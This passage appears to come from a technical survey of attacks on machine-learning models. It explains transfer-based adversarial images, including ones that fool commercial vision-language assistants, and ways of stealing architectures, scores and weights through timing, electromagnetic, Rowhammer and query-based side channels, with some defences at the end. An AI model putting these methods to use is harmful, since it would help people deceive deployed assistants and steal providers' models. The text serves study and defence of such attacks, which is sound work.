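The simplest attack of this kind takes a single step. Let $L$ be the surrogate's loss on an input $x$ with its correct answer. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ has one entry for every number in the input (for an image, every colour value of every pixel), and the sign of each entry shows whether raising that number would raise the loss. The attacker moves every number by the same small amount $\varepsilon$, in whichever direction makes the loss larger:

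$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L).$$

A targeted attack aims at one particular wrong answer, so the attacker computes the loss for that answer and subtracts the step instead of adding it. Stronger methods take many small steps and recompute the gradient each time.

The formula uses only the signs of the surrogate's gradient, which is part of the reason a rough surrogate can be good enough. If the surrogate's gradient has entries $g_i$ and the victim's has entries $v_i$, a small step changes the victim's loss by about

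$$\varepsilon \sum_i \mathrm{sign}(g_i)\, v_i.$$

When all the signs agree, the step works as well as it would in a white-box attack. When they agree only by chance, the terms mostly cancel and the loss barely changes. If they agree on entries that make up 60% of the total size of the victim's gradient, the loss rises by 60% − 40% = 20% of what a white-box attacker would achieve. That can still be enough to cause a wrong answer, because a typical input image contains about 150,000 numbers and the effects of many small changes add up.

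Two separately trained networks agree more often than chance because they learned the same task, often from similar images, and so depend on many of the same patterns. The architecture probably matters because it affects which patterns a network can easily use. Kernel sizes and pooling, for example, determine which pixels a layer combines and how much fine detail reaches the next one. This is an after-the-fact explanation, and it doesn't predict how well adversarial inputs will transfer between a given pair of networks.

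### What the architecture was worth to DeepSniffer

Hu and colleagues tested how much their recovered architectures helped in attacking ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier. They used 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, with 100 from each of ten classes. The attacks were targeted, meaning they aimed for a specific wrong label, which is harder than causing any error. Each attack used four surrogates at once, reasoning that an image that fools four networks is more likely to fool a fifth.

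| Source of the four surrogates | Targeted success on ResNet-18 |
|---|---|
| Mixed (SqueezeNet, Inception, AlexNet, DenseNet) | 14.6% |
| VGG family | 18.1% |
| DenseNet family | 25.5% |
| ResNet family | 43% |
| Architectures recovered by DeepSniffer | 75.9% |

The recovered list of layers contained small errors, and none of the four sets of layer sizes was correct, so an attacker can apparently benefit from an imperfect copy of the design.

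The paper's headline comparison, 75.9% against a range of 14.6% to 25.5%, leaves out the ResNet row. An attacker who guessed the right family would have reached 43%, and ResNets are a common choice. The ResNet surrogates were the 34-, 50-, 101- and 152-layer versions, so the comparison doesn't include the public ResNet-18 design, which would presumably have done at least as well as an imperfect reconstruction of it. If the victim uses a published architecture, then, the attacker mainly learns from the leak which one to pick.

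Hu and colleagues also tried random sets of four surrogates on one pair of classes. The average success rate was 17% and the best was 34%, and every set that exceeded 20% contained a ResNet. This supports the claim that the architecture family matters. It also suggests that an attacker who can query the service but has no hardware access can submit images made on each family in turn and see which works best.

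The test used only one victim network, so it can't show how large the gain would be on others. The gain in the ModelSpy experiments was smaller, at roughly 20 percentage points. More generally, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) found in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* that studies of transfer often assume the attacker has the victim's training dataset or knows how many classes the victim distinguishes. Such knowledge inflates the success rates. A leaked architecture reveals the number of classes, through the size of the last layer, but not the training images.

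### Identifying a public model from its response times

In *Stealing the Invisible*, Shukla, Alam and colleagues (2024) used only an ordinary customer's access to identify which public model a service was built on. The 27 candidates were public pre-trained models, 25 of them convolutional networks and two of them vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. The researchers fine-tuned every layer of each model on CIFAR-10, so the weights no longer matched the public ones.

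In the first of the attack's two stages, the attacker records the range of response times for each candidate model and keeps the models whose range includes the victim's time. This works because deeper networks usually take longer to answer. The ranges overlap, in one case for six models, so timing can only produce a shortlist.

The second stage uses adversarial images to distinguish between the shortlisted networks. An image made to fool one network often fools others too, but they give different wrong answers. The attacker picks the images on which the shortlisted networks differ most, sends them to the service, and compares its answers with those recorded earlier for each candidate. Each image counts as one vote, and the attacker selects the architecture with the most votes.

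A service's model will have different weights from any copy the attacker has profiled. Shukla and colleagues therefore trained 15 versions of each architecture, ten for profiling and five for testing. The top class alone varied too much between versions of the same architecture, so they used the top five classes and their probabilities.

The correct architecture reached the shortlist for 98.5% of the 135 test models, and the full attack identified 88.8% on average. It needed ten timing measurements and five adversarial images, while an earlier method without timing needed at least 100 queries. The failures were concentrated in a few architectures. In one set of results, the attack identified all five test models for 24 of the 27 architectures and four of five for another. Since the best overall accuracy was 92.59%, it must have missed nearly every test model of the remaining two.

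These numbers come from favourable conditions. Shukla and colleagues ran both the profiled models and the victims on their own server, whereas an attacker would not normally know what hardware a commercial service uses or how busy it is. The attack also needs the service to return probabilities for five classes, which is half of the classes in CIFAR-10. A provider could pad every response to a fixed time, which would remove the shortlist but not the second stage. The attacker would then need more adversarial images to distinguish all 27 candidates.

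Shukla and colleagues identified the model but did not try to fool it. The DeepSniffer results suggest that identification would help. An attacker who knows the public model can also download its original weights and fine-tune them, which should give a closer surrogate than training from scratch. But no one has measured the gain from the whole sequence of identifying the model, fine-tuning a surrogate and crafting adversarial inputs.

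### Estimating the gradient from scores

With access to the victim's scores, the attacker can do without transfer. They compute the loss $L$ from the returned scores, nudge one number in the input up and down by a small amount $\sigma$, and compare the results:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x + \sigma e_i) - L(x - \sigma e_i)}{2\sigma}.$$

Here $e_i$ is a vector with 1 in position $i$ and 0 everywhere else, so only the $i$-th number changes. Suppose $\sigma = 0.01$ and the two losses are 2.31 and 2.27. The estimate is

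$$\frac{2.31 - 2.27}{0.02} = 2,$$

and the attacker knows that raising this number raises the loss.

In the hard-label setting, both queries would almost certainly return the same label. The attacker would assign both the same loss, so the difference and the estimate would be zero. The same would happen for nearly every other number in the input. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) explains that the label typically changes only when an input crosses the decision boundary or moves close to it.

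Coarse scores cause a similar problem. If the model rounded its scores so that the attacker could compute losses only to one decimal place, 2.31 and 2.27 would both become 2.3, and the estimate would again be zero. The attacker would have to use a larger $\sigma$, which makes the approximation less accurate. This is a practical concern because small devices often store scores as 8-bit integers.

Even with precise scores, estimating a full gradient this way takes two queries for each number in the input, or 1,568 for a 28×28 greyscale image and over 300,000 for a 224×224 colour photograph. Practical attacks therefore estimate a few entries of the gradient at a time, or change many input numbers at once in random directions.

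### Reading scores from a microcontroller

Coqueret and Sentieys (2023), in *When Side-Channel Attacks Break the Black-Box Property of Embedded Artificial Intelligence*, obtained a classifier's scores from electromagnetic emissions. The classifier was based on DenseNet and sorted handwritten digits from MNIST into ten classes. It ran on an STM32-F767, a small board with an ARM Cortex-M7 processor, and stored its inputs, weights and intermediate values as 8-bit integers to save memory.

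The leak was in the final step, which turns logits into probabilities. The open-source library on the board starts this step by finding the largest logit. The processor loads each logit from memory and compares it with the largest so far, and the emissions vary slightly with the value it loads. Hiding the scores from users does not remove this leak, because a device that reports only a label still has to find the largest logit. The attack works the same way whatever layers come before the final step, so the attacker does not need to know the architecture.

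Attackers need to know the hardware and software library in advance and have an identical board to practise on. Coqueret and Sentieys recorded 1.9 million runs on such a board and trained decoders to match emissions to logits. A trained classifier rarely produces high logits, so they altered the library on the practice board to make every logit value equally common.

The share of logits recovered depended heavily on the decoder. A standard statistical method recovered about 66% of the logits after 11 recordings of the same prediction, and a simple linear classifier reached about 80% after ten. A small neural network recovered all ten logits within five recordings. The laboratory set-up made recovery easier by marking when the final step began, though Coqueret and Sentieys say this step is easy to recognise in the signal.

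They then passed the recovered scores to ZOO (short for zeroth order optimisation), an attack from 2017 that uses finite differences. For a target answer $t$, ZOO tries to reduce the margin

$$\max_{i \neq t} \log p_i - \log p_t = \max_{i \neq t} z_i - z_t.$$

The two sides are equal because the softmax denominator cancels. An attacker can therefore compute the margin from either logits or probabilities, whichever the device leaks. When the margin is negative, the attacker's answer scores higher than the original one.

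For comparison, Coqueret and Sentieys trained a surrogate with the same architecture as the victim on 10% of the training images, labeled by the victim.

| Method | Adversarial images that fooled the device | Average size of the change | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked scores with ZOO | 100% | 7.54 | 1.9 million |
| Surrogate with the same architecture | 56.61% | 5.80 | 6,000 |

ZOO's 100% is true by construction, because ZOO works on the victim itself and any adversarial image it produces has already fooled the victim. Coqueret and Sentieys acknowledge that the 10,000 steps they allowed were sometimes too few to produce one, so 100% is not the share of attempts that succeeded. The surrogate's 56.61% is more informative, because over 40% of its images failed to fool the victim even though it had the exact architecture.

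Using the leak took over 300 times as many queries as using the surrogate, but nearly all of them went to the practice board, and the attacker can reuse that work against other models on the same hardware and library. Coqueret and Sentieys estimate a worst case of 50,000 recordings on the victim's device for each adversarial image, with five recordings at each of 10,000 steps. This seems to allow for one set of scores per step, but a finite difference needs two, so the true number is probably higher.

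### Attacks that use only labels

The zero estimate above might suggest that a hard-label attacker is stuck, but they can measure something other than the loss. Starting from $x$, the attacker picks a direction $\theta$ and finds how far they must go before the label changes from $y$ to something else:

$$g(\theta) = \min\{\lambda > 0 : f(x + \lambda\theta/\lVert\theta\rVert) \neq y\}.$$

In this formula, $f$ returns only a label. The distance $g(\theta)$ usually changes gradually with the direction $\theta$, so the attacker can apply finite differences to it to search for the direction in which the boundary is closest.

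To measure the distance, the attacker finds one point where the label has changed and then repeatedly halves the interval between that point and $x$. Ten halvings narrow it to about a thousandth of its original length. A hard-label attacker might therefore need about ten queries for a measurement that an attacker with scores can make with one. Coqueret and Sentieys needed five recordings of each prediction to read the scores, so by this very rough estimate their leak would only halve the number of queries. They left the comparison with label-only attacks to future work.

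Estimates of the number of queries an attack needs range from under 1,000, according to Vassilev and colleagues, to the tens of thousands that label-only attacks can need, according to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026). The number depends on the model and on how small a change the attacker will accept. Public surrogates can reduce it. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) uses a surrogate's gradient as an initial guess at the right direction, then corrects it with queries to the victim model. A surrogate built with the leaked architecture might give a better guess, which would make the leak useful even to an attacker who sees only labels.

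A service can look for long runs of nearly identical queries by recording what each customer sends (stateful detection). Leaked scores would not help an attacker avoid this, because estimating a gradient from scores also takes many similar queries. An image made on a surrogate may need only one query, and a leaked architecture raises the chance that this first attempt works. The architecture leak therefore has a clearer benefit than leaked scores against a service that monitors its customers.

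When the attacker has the device in hand, as in the experiment by Coqueret and Sentieys, nobody monitors the queries, so the attacker could run a label-only attack for as long as it took. The score leak becomes necessary when the device does not reveal even labels, for example if a camera passes its decision straight to another component. Coqueret and Sentieys point out that their method also works in that case.

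### Public surrogates against current vision-language models

Many commercial assistants now accept images, and recent research suggests that an attacker can often fool them without inside knowledge of the model. A vision-language model contains a vision encoder, which turns an image into vectors that the language model can process. The attacker downloads several public encoders and alters an image until they produce vectors similar to those of a different image, the target. If the commercial model's encoder responds in a similar way, the assistant will describe the target instead of what a person sees in the altered image.

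Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, used five public models as surrogates. Three were versions of CLIP, a widely used encoder that links images with text. They allowed each colour value to change by at most 16 steps out of 255. In August 2026 they tested 1,000 pairs of images on each of five recent commercial models and compared their method with two earlier ones that used the same surrogates.

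| Commercial model | Better of the two earlier attacks | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |

The attacker made these images without querying the commercial models or using any leak. Jia and colleagues improved the method by matching local regions as well as whole images, and by adjusting brightness and colour during the attack so that the result depended less on any one encoder. In their tests on GPT-5.4, using the same five surrogates, an attack from 2025 succeeded 21.9% of the time and the new one 67.2%, a gain of 45 percentage points with no new knowledge of the victim. In DeepSniffer's test, replacing public ResNets with the recovered architecture gained about 33 points. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but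 the results suggest that improving the method can help as much as learning more about the victim.

The test for success is fairly lenient. The commercial model writes a short caption for the altered image and another for the target image, and a language model rates their similarity from 0 to 1, with 0.5 or higher counting as a success. The average rating for GPT-5.6 Sol was only 0.509. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used the same threshold and instructed the rating model to ignore fine details. The results show that the commercial model often names the target's main subject, but they don't show that an attacker can control what the model does. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), which studied a similar attack,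 also tested only captions and leaves open whether the gains would hold when a user asks specific questions about an image.

Older attacks don't necessarily keep working against newer models. Wang and colleagues found that one from 2025 succeeded on 68.1% of images against GPT-4o but only 23.0% against GPT-5.4. Their own method succeeded on 92.5% and 60.8%, respectively. It did better against Claude 4.7 (76.5%) than against Claude 4.6 (69.2%), so newer models are not always harder to fool. Because the providers don't publish their designs, it is difficult to say what caused these differences.

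Processing images before they reach the model lowers the attack's success rate but does not stop the attack. Jia and colleagues tried six treatments on 100 pairs of images for each of six commercial models. With no treatment, the attack succeeded 85.5% of the time on average. JPEG compression reduced this to 80.3%, and the most effective treatment, a neural network designed to remove adversarial changes, reduced it to 58.7%.

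Other experiments have had much less success. *JECA^2* (2026) attacked models that judge whether an image is a forgery and explain why, then tried the same images on three older commercial models. Between 11.9% and 18.2% of the images worked, compared with 2.7% for random noise. The paper calls this limited transfer and attributes it partly to the commercial models' unknown vision encoders and image preprocessing. A side channel might reveal these details. But the task and the surrogates also differ from those in the captioning studies, so missing architectural knowledge may not be the main reason for the low figures.

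Open models can partly test whether a matching encoder helps. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports that LLaVA uses a version of CLIP, while Qwen2.5-VL has its own encoder. Three of the five surrogates in the study by Jia and colleagues belong to the CLIP family, so LLaVA should be easier to fool, and it was. The new attack succeeded on 88.5% of images against a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model and 82.1% against a Qwen2.5-VL model of similar size, a difference of 6.4 points. For one of the two strongest earlier attacks, the difference was 14.2 points (83.9% and 69.7%). The comparison isn't controlled, because the models differ in other ways too, but a related encoder does seem to help, though less for the best attack.

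For the largest models, a leaked architecture would also be hard to use, because the attacker has to train the surrogate. That takes little compute for ResNet-18 but far more than most attackers have for a frontier language model. The vision encoder of a vision-language model is a more realistic target, especially if a leak showed that the provider had adapted a public encoder whose weights the attacker could download. None of these experiments tested that on a commercial model. On current evidence, the architecture leak is likely to help most against smaller, specialised networks that an attacker has the compute to retrain and that have no similar public model, such as a custom classifier inside a device.

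## Copying a model from partly leaked weights

The surrogates in the previous section shared at most the victim's architecture, and the attacker had to train all their weights from scratch. Some leaks also reveal part of the weights. An attacker can then keep the known values and train only the rest, which can produce a much closer copy.

### What counts as a copy

*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines model extraction as an attempt to replicate what the target model does. This definition doesn't specify how exact the copy must be. The loosest standard is accuracy, where the copy gives the correct answer about as often as the target. Fidelity is stricter and requires the copy to give the same answer as the target, right or wrong. The strictest standard requires the copy to have the same weights.

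High accuracy does not guarantee high fidelity. Two classifiers that each label 90% of images correctly might disagree on up to 20% of them if they make their mistakes on different images.

An attacker who just wants to avoid paying for a service needs only an accurate copy. To craft adversarial inputs, the attacker needs a copy that responds to small changes in an image much as the victim does. Membership inference usually relies on scores, so even a copy that matches all of the victim's labels may not be enough. A copy with the same weights supports any white-box attack and is also the best guide to which stored bits to flip to change the victim's behaviour.

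### Reading weight bits with Rowhammer

In *DeepSteal* (2021), Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues used Rowhammer to read a model's weights without changing them. This works because a vulnerable memory cell flips only when its neighbours hold the right values. If the cell holds 0, it flips reliably only when the cells directly above and below it both hold 1. The attacker controls the vulnerable cell and one neighbour, while the other neighbour holds a bit of the victim's weights. When the attacker sets their own neighbour to 1, the victim's bit is 1 if the cell flips and 0 if it doesn't.

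DeepSteal flips bits only in the attacker's own memory, so here the fault acts as a side channel. An earlier attack, RAMBleed, read cryptographic keys the same way, but it needed two copies of the secret in memory, while DeepSteal needs one.

The attacker runs a program on the victim's machine without administrator rights and never sees the model's answers. Rakin and colleagues assume that the attacker already knows the architecture, perhaps from one of the leaks described earlier, and has up to 10% of the labelled training data.

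#### What a few bits reveal about a weight

The victim models stored each weight as an 8-bit signed integer, with a value from −128 to 127. The leading bit gives the sign, and each further bit halves the remaining range. The table shows this for one weight whose true value is 77, or 01001101 in binary.

| Leading bits known | Possible values | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| None | −128 to 127 | −0.5 |
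| 0 | 0 to 127 | 63.5 |
| 01 | 64 to 127 | 95.5 |
| 010 | 64 to 95 | 79.5 |
| All eight | 77 | 77 |

How much a leaked bit narrows down a weight depends on the bit's position. An attacker who knows only that the last bit is 1 knows that the weight is odd, but it could still be any odd number from −127 to 127. Rakin and colleagues therefore kept a bit only if they also knew every more significant bit in the same weight.

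They then trained a copy of the network. Weights with all eight bits known stayed fixed, and weights with no known leading bit trained freely. For the rest, they added a penalty to the usual training loss $L$:

$$\min_W \; \mathbb{E}\big[L(f(x; W), y)\big] + \lambda \sum_l \lVert W^l - W^l_{\text{mean}} \rVert.$$

Here $W^l$ holds the partly known weights of layer $l$, $W^l_{\text{mean}}$ holds the midpoints of their ranges, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The first term rewards correct answers, and the second pulls each weight towards the middle of its range. If training still pushes a weight outside its range, the program moves it back to the nearest edge, so a weight known to start with 01 can't fall below 64. The last few training steps use neither the penalty nor the limits.

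The midpoint is a crude guess, because most weights in a trained network are close to zero. This may be one reason the penalty helped little when the attacker had few bits.

#### How close the copies came

The main tests used CIFAR-10. The table gives the results for ResNet-18, a network with 11 million weights, when the attacker used only leading bits. The last column shows how many of the copy's adversarial images the victim still labelled correctly, so lower is better for the attacker.

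| What the attacker had | Days of leakage | Accuracy of copy | Fidelity | Victim's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture only | 0 | 73.18% | 74.29% | 61.33% |
| Leading bits after 1,500 rounds | 3.9 | 76.61% | 77.56% | 50.4% |
| Leading bits after 3,000 rounds | 7.8 | 86.93% | 88.51% | 8.13% |
| Leading bits after 4,000 rounds | 10.4 | 89.59% | 91.6% | 1.61% |
| The whole model (white-box) | – | 93.16% | 100% | 0% |

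After 4,000 rounds, the attacker had recovered about 90% of the leading bits, or between 11% and 12% of all the bits in the model. The attacker knew little more than the signs of the weights, but this was enough to make adversarial images nearly as effective as white-box ones. Adding the other leaked bits made almost no difference for ResNet-18, but it raised the accuracy of the VGG-11 copy from 81.56% to 84.59%.

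The paper's main claim is over 90% accuracy on residual networks. ResNet-34 reached 90.16% after 17.4 days, and a wider network reached 91.93%. ResNet-18 was just below 90% in the table above but reached 90.02% in another comparison.

The copy was much less useful for crafting adversarial images when the victim had been trained to resist them. The victim, a ResNet-18, had an accuracy of 83.62% and the copy 82.84%, but the two agreed on only 81.67% of images. The victim still correctly labelled 76.78% of the adversarial images made with the copy, compared with 80.42% for those made with a copy built from the architecture alone and 43.12% in a white-box attack.

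The gap was also wider on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the leak raised the copy's accuracy from 32.81% to about 59%, roughly ten percentage points below the victim's. With only 2% of the CIFAR-10 training data, the ResNet-18 copy still reached about 80% accuracy.

The attack read 95.7% of bits correctly on average. In tests with artificial errors, an error rate of up to 5% had a negligible effect on the ResNet-18 copy.

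The experiments ran the models on the CPU of a desktop computer with DDR3 memory. A model running on a GPU normally keeps its weights in the GPU's own memory, which this attack did not target. Newer DDR4 memory has a protection that refreshes the rows next to any row that a program accesses unusually often. Rakin and colleagues cite published ways around that protection and expect similar attack times, but they did not test this.

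### Recovering weights from physical measurements

An attacker with physical access to the device may not need to fill in any missing weights. Rakin and colleagues mention Hermes, a 2021 attack that eavesdrops on the PCIe link between the processor and the GPU. All the weights cross this link when the GPU loads the model. The title of the Hermes paper claims "lossless inference accuracy" for the stolen copy.

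Other physical attacks infer the weights from the arithmetic itself. In *CSI Neural Network*, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2018) measured the power consumption and electromagnetic emissions of chips running small, fully connected networks. They recovered the activation functions, the number and sizes of the layers, and the weights.

The method comes from attacks on cryptographic keys. A processor can't add up all the products in a layer at once, so it keeps a running total:

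$$s_j = s_{j-1} + w_j x_j.$$

When the total changes from $s_{j-1}$ to $s_j$, some bits in the register that stores it flip, and each flip uses a little energy. A change from 0110 to 0011, for example, flips two bits. An attacker who knows the inputs can guess a value for $w_1$, calculate how many bits should flip for each input, and compare these predictions with the measurements. The correct guess should give the highest correlation. The attacker then uses $w_1$ to find $w_2$, and repeats this for the remaining weights.

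Working one weight at a time keeps the search manageable. A 16-bit weight between −5 and 5 has about 35,000 possible values. Finding nine weights separately takes about 315,000 guesses, whereas finding them together would take about $10^{41}$.

#### From microcontrollers to GPUs

The chips in the CSI Neural Network study did one operation at a time, but a GPU does many at once and its exact timing varies between runs, which makes the signal much noisier. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) showed that the method still works on two Nvidia Jetson boards, which are common in robots and cameras. They removed the heat sink, placed a small probe near the chip, and first practised on an identical board with weights they had chosen.

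| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the weights | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integer |
| Layers attacked | 2 | 1 |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564 | 316 |
| Most recordings needed | 20 million | 3 million |
| Time to collect recordings | 10 days | 1 day |

The victim model was based on EfficientNet, an image classifier with millions of parameters, so the attack recovered only a tiny fraction of it. Analysing the recordings took about six minutes per 16-bit weight. At that rate, a million weights would take over 11 years on one machine, although an attacker could split the work across many. Horvath and colleagues considered a full extraction beyond their resources but within reach of a well-funded company or state.

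Newer GPUs do most of their matrix multiplication in dedicated circuits called Tensor Cores. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) recovered weights from Tensor Cores for the first time, using a small two-layer network. They modelled the combined energy use of 32 parallel threads instead of one, and reduced the number of recordings needed by combining measurements from several calculations that use the same weight. In an exploratory test, they also detected emissions from a language model running on an RTX 4090, a high-end desktop GPU, from one metre away through glass, though this falls far short of recovering a whole language model's weights.

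### Why deeper layers are harder

In the BarraCUDA paper, Horvath and colleagues expected deeper layers to need no more recordings than the first ones, because the method makes no assumptions about a layer's inputs. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the BarraCUDA paper, contradicts this. The researchers simulated an attacker who could observe every bit flip without noise, and measured how many recordings it took to build a copy as accurate as the victim model. For comparison, they included recovering a complete key for AES, a standard encryption method.

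| Target | Layers | Weights | Noise-free recordings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES | 1 | 16 (key bytes) | Under 10 |
| Small image classifier | 8 | 550,000 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | Over 200,000 |

The number of recordings needed seems to depend more on a network's depth than on its size. VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have similar numbers of weights here, but ResNet-18 needed at least ten times as many recordings. Within VGG-11, the number needed also rose from 500 for the second layer to 5,000 for the fifth.

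Weights in a classifier's later layers are harder to recover partly because the classifier gradually discards information. Thousands of different photographs may produce similar values in those layers, many of them zero, but the attacker needs varied inputs to a layer to tell one possible weight from another. Encryption, by contrast, mixes its data thoroughly.

Rounding also makes the weights harder to recover. A 16-bit floating-point number can represent only certain values, and the gaps between them grow with the size of the number. Suppose the running total is 8, the next input is 1, and the attacker wants to know whether the weight is 0.5 or 0.50049, the next value the format allows. The exact totals would be 8.5 and 8.50049, but between 8 and 16 the allowed values are about 0.008 apart, so for this input the processor stores 8.5 and flips the same bits with either weight. Even 150,000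 perfect recordings were not enough to recover every weight of the small classifier exactly.

The same rounding makes small errors in the copy matter less, because later additions often round them away. This is why 5,000 recordings were enough to match the victim's accuracy. In VGG-11, some weights multiplied inputs that were always zero, so the attacker couldn't recover those weights but didn't need them either.

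To make the noise in their simulation realistic, Qaiss and colleagues adjusted it until the simulation roughly reproduced the BarraCUDA results. They then attacked a trained EfficientNet using 12.24 million recordings, and recovered only 33.9% of the weights in the first layer exactly, and 1.74% in the second. When they copied the BarraCUDA conditions instead, they recovered 85.76% and 76.39%, but in that test the network had random weights, and the attacker used the true earlier weights at each step, so mistakes could not build up. The noise level is an estimate, but the comparison suggests that recovering a layer or two of an untrained network is weak evidence that an attacker could steal a complete trained one.

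Partial recovery can still be useful. The attacker can tell where the method starts to fail, because the best guess for each weight no longer stands out from the other guesses. They can keep the layers before that point and retrain the rest. In the noise-free tests, each additional recovered layer reduced the training data needed and made adversarial inputs transfer better.

DeepSteal avoids the depth problem because it reads stored bits rather than the results of calculations. It recovered at least 88% of the leading bits in every layer of ResNet-18.

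### Solving for weights from queries

Cryptanalytic extraction uses the model's own answers to solve for its weights. It works on networks whose activation function is ReLU. Consider a network with two inputs and a single hidden neuron:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = a \cdot \max(0,\; w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + b) + c.$$

While the sum inside the brackets is negative, the neuron contributes nothing and the output stays flat. Once the sum is positive, the output rises or falls in a straight line. The attacker looks for critical points, the inputs where the slope suddenly changes because the neuron switches on or off. At such a point, the slope changes by $a w_1$ in the direction of $x_1$ and by $a w_2$ in the direction of $x_2$. If these changes are 6 and −12, then $w_2$ is −2 times $w_1$.

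The attacker does not need the exact size of the weights, because doubling $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$ while halving $a$ gives the same outputs. The sign is harder to recover. At $z = 0$, the slope of $\max(0, z)$ changes from 0 to 1, and that of $\max(0, -z)$ changes from −1 to 0. Both changes equal 1, so the attacker can't tell from the change alone on which side the neuron is active. In a deeper network, they have to determine the signs in each layer before moving on to the next.

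Qaiss and colleagues note that such attacks now run in polynomial time, so the work grows at a manageable rate with network size, and that a 2025 version needs only labels. This is consistent with the NP-hardness result mentioned earlier, which covers every possible network. The attacks work on relatively small or simple networks that typically calculate with 64-bit precision. Commercial models usually use 16 bits or fewer, and this coarser rounding makes tiny changes in slope hard to measure.

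#### Watching the neurons switch

A side channel can reveal when a neuron switches even if the model's answer does not change. *Leaky Nets* (2021) used timing to do this on small embedded devices, where the ReLU took a different amount of time for positive and negative sums. Suppose a neuron switches when a reference input reaches $p$ and all other inputs are zero. With another input $x_k$ set to its maximum of 255, it switches when the reference input reaches $q$. At both points the sum is zero:

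$$p\,w_{\text{ref}} + b = 0, \qquad q\,w_{\text{ref}} + 255\,w_k + b = 0.$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives

$$\frac{w_k}{w_{\text{ref}}} = \frac{p - q}{255}.$$

For example, if $p = 100$ and $q = 49$, then $w_k$ is 0.2 times the reference weight. The inputs are whole numbers, so the result is approximate.

A ReLU designed to take the same time whatever the sign of its input can still leak that sign through electromagnetic emissions. *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on a library that uses this defence. To avoid a branch, the library turns the sign into 32 bits, all ones or all zeros, and uses them to keep the number or set it to zero. The emissions depend on which set of bits the processor handles. From a single recording, the attack correctly identified whether a neuron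 was on or off 85.9% of the time, and more recordings improved this. If the errors were independent, a majority vote over five recordings would be right about 98% of the time.

Reading each neuron directly helps with two difficult steps. The attacker can find critical points inside the network even when the service returns only a label, and can see on which side of a critical point the neuron is active, which reveals the neuron's sign without further queries. The method also works on networks that are not fully connected, such as convolutional ones, because the attacker can examine neurons separately. But unlike the query-only version, it requires physical access to the device.

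### What limits larger attacks

The number of weights is the most obvious limit. In the ResNet-18 test, DeepSteal leaked just under a million leading bits per day. At that rate, leaking 90% of the leading bits of a language model with 7 billion weights would take about 18 years. This is a rough estimate, because the reported times for different networks are not proportional to their size. Attacks that take weeks also become less useful if the provider replaces the model in the meantime.

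Quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits, affects each attack differently. An attacker reading leaked memory has fewer bits to recover. An attacker using physical measurements has only 256 values to try for an 8-bit weight. But on the Jetson Orin Nano, one instruction often multiplies four 8-bit weights and adds up the results, so the attacker has to guess all four together, from $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) combinations. Horvath and colleagues avoided this in a single fully connected layer by setting three of the four inputs to zero, but an attacker can't set the inputs directly deeper in a network. Quantization mostly makes cryptanalytic extraction harder because it reduces precision.

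An attacker may need to recover far fewer weights if the target is a fine-tuned public model. *Kraken*, by Horvath and colleagues, points to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to them. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with 16.8 million weights, two matrices of width 8 contain only 65,536 weights, or about 0.4% as many. An attacker who knows the public model needs to recover only the thin matrices. The reduction is clearest if the provider stores these matrices separately, but many providers could instead merge them into the original weights.

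If the leak is incomplete, the attacker also needs data and computing power for the final training. For CIFAR-10, a few thousand labelled photographs are enough. For a language model or a medical classifier, suitable data might have been the most expensive part of building the original. An attacker could ask the service to label new data, but would then face the query costs and monitoring that a hardware leak otherwise avoids.

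### Defences against weight leakage

Memory encryption is the most direct defence against DeepSteal, because the attacker would read encrypted bits. Rakin and colleagues consider software that decrypts weights only when it needs them, but worry about the overhead. They cite a delay of 8 processor cycles for each 128-bit block, which holds sixteen 8-bit weights. If a single 3 GHz core handled one block at a time, this would add about 2 milliseconds to a ResNet-18 prediction but more than a second per token for a model with 7 billion weights. Processing blocks in parallel would reduce this delay, which Rakin and colleagues did not measure.

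A trusted execution environment can do the encryption in hardware instead. In 2021, large models did not fit in these environments' protected memory, so the processor had to keep moving data in and out, which slowed it considerably. Memory encryption protects the link to the GPU only if it covers that traffic too. It also does not stop BarraCUDA, because the chip has to decrypt the weights before calculating with them.

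Masking protects the calculation itself. For each run, the program picks a random number $r$ and splits a weight $w$ into $r$ and $w - r$. It multiplies both parts by the input and adds the results:

$$r x + (w - r)x = w x.$$

Measurements of either part alone no longer correlate with $w$, but the number of multiplications doubles. The ReLU also needs special treatment because the ReLU of a sum is not generally the sum of the ReLUs. An attacker can also try to combine measurements of both parts, which takes many more recordings.

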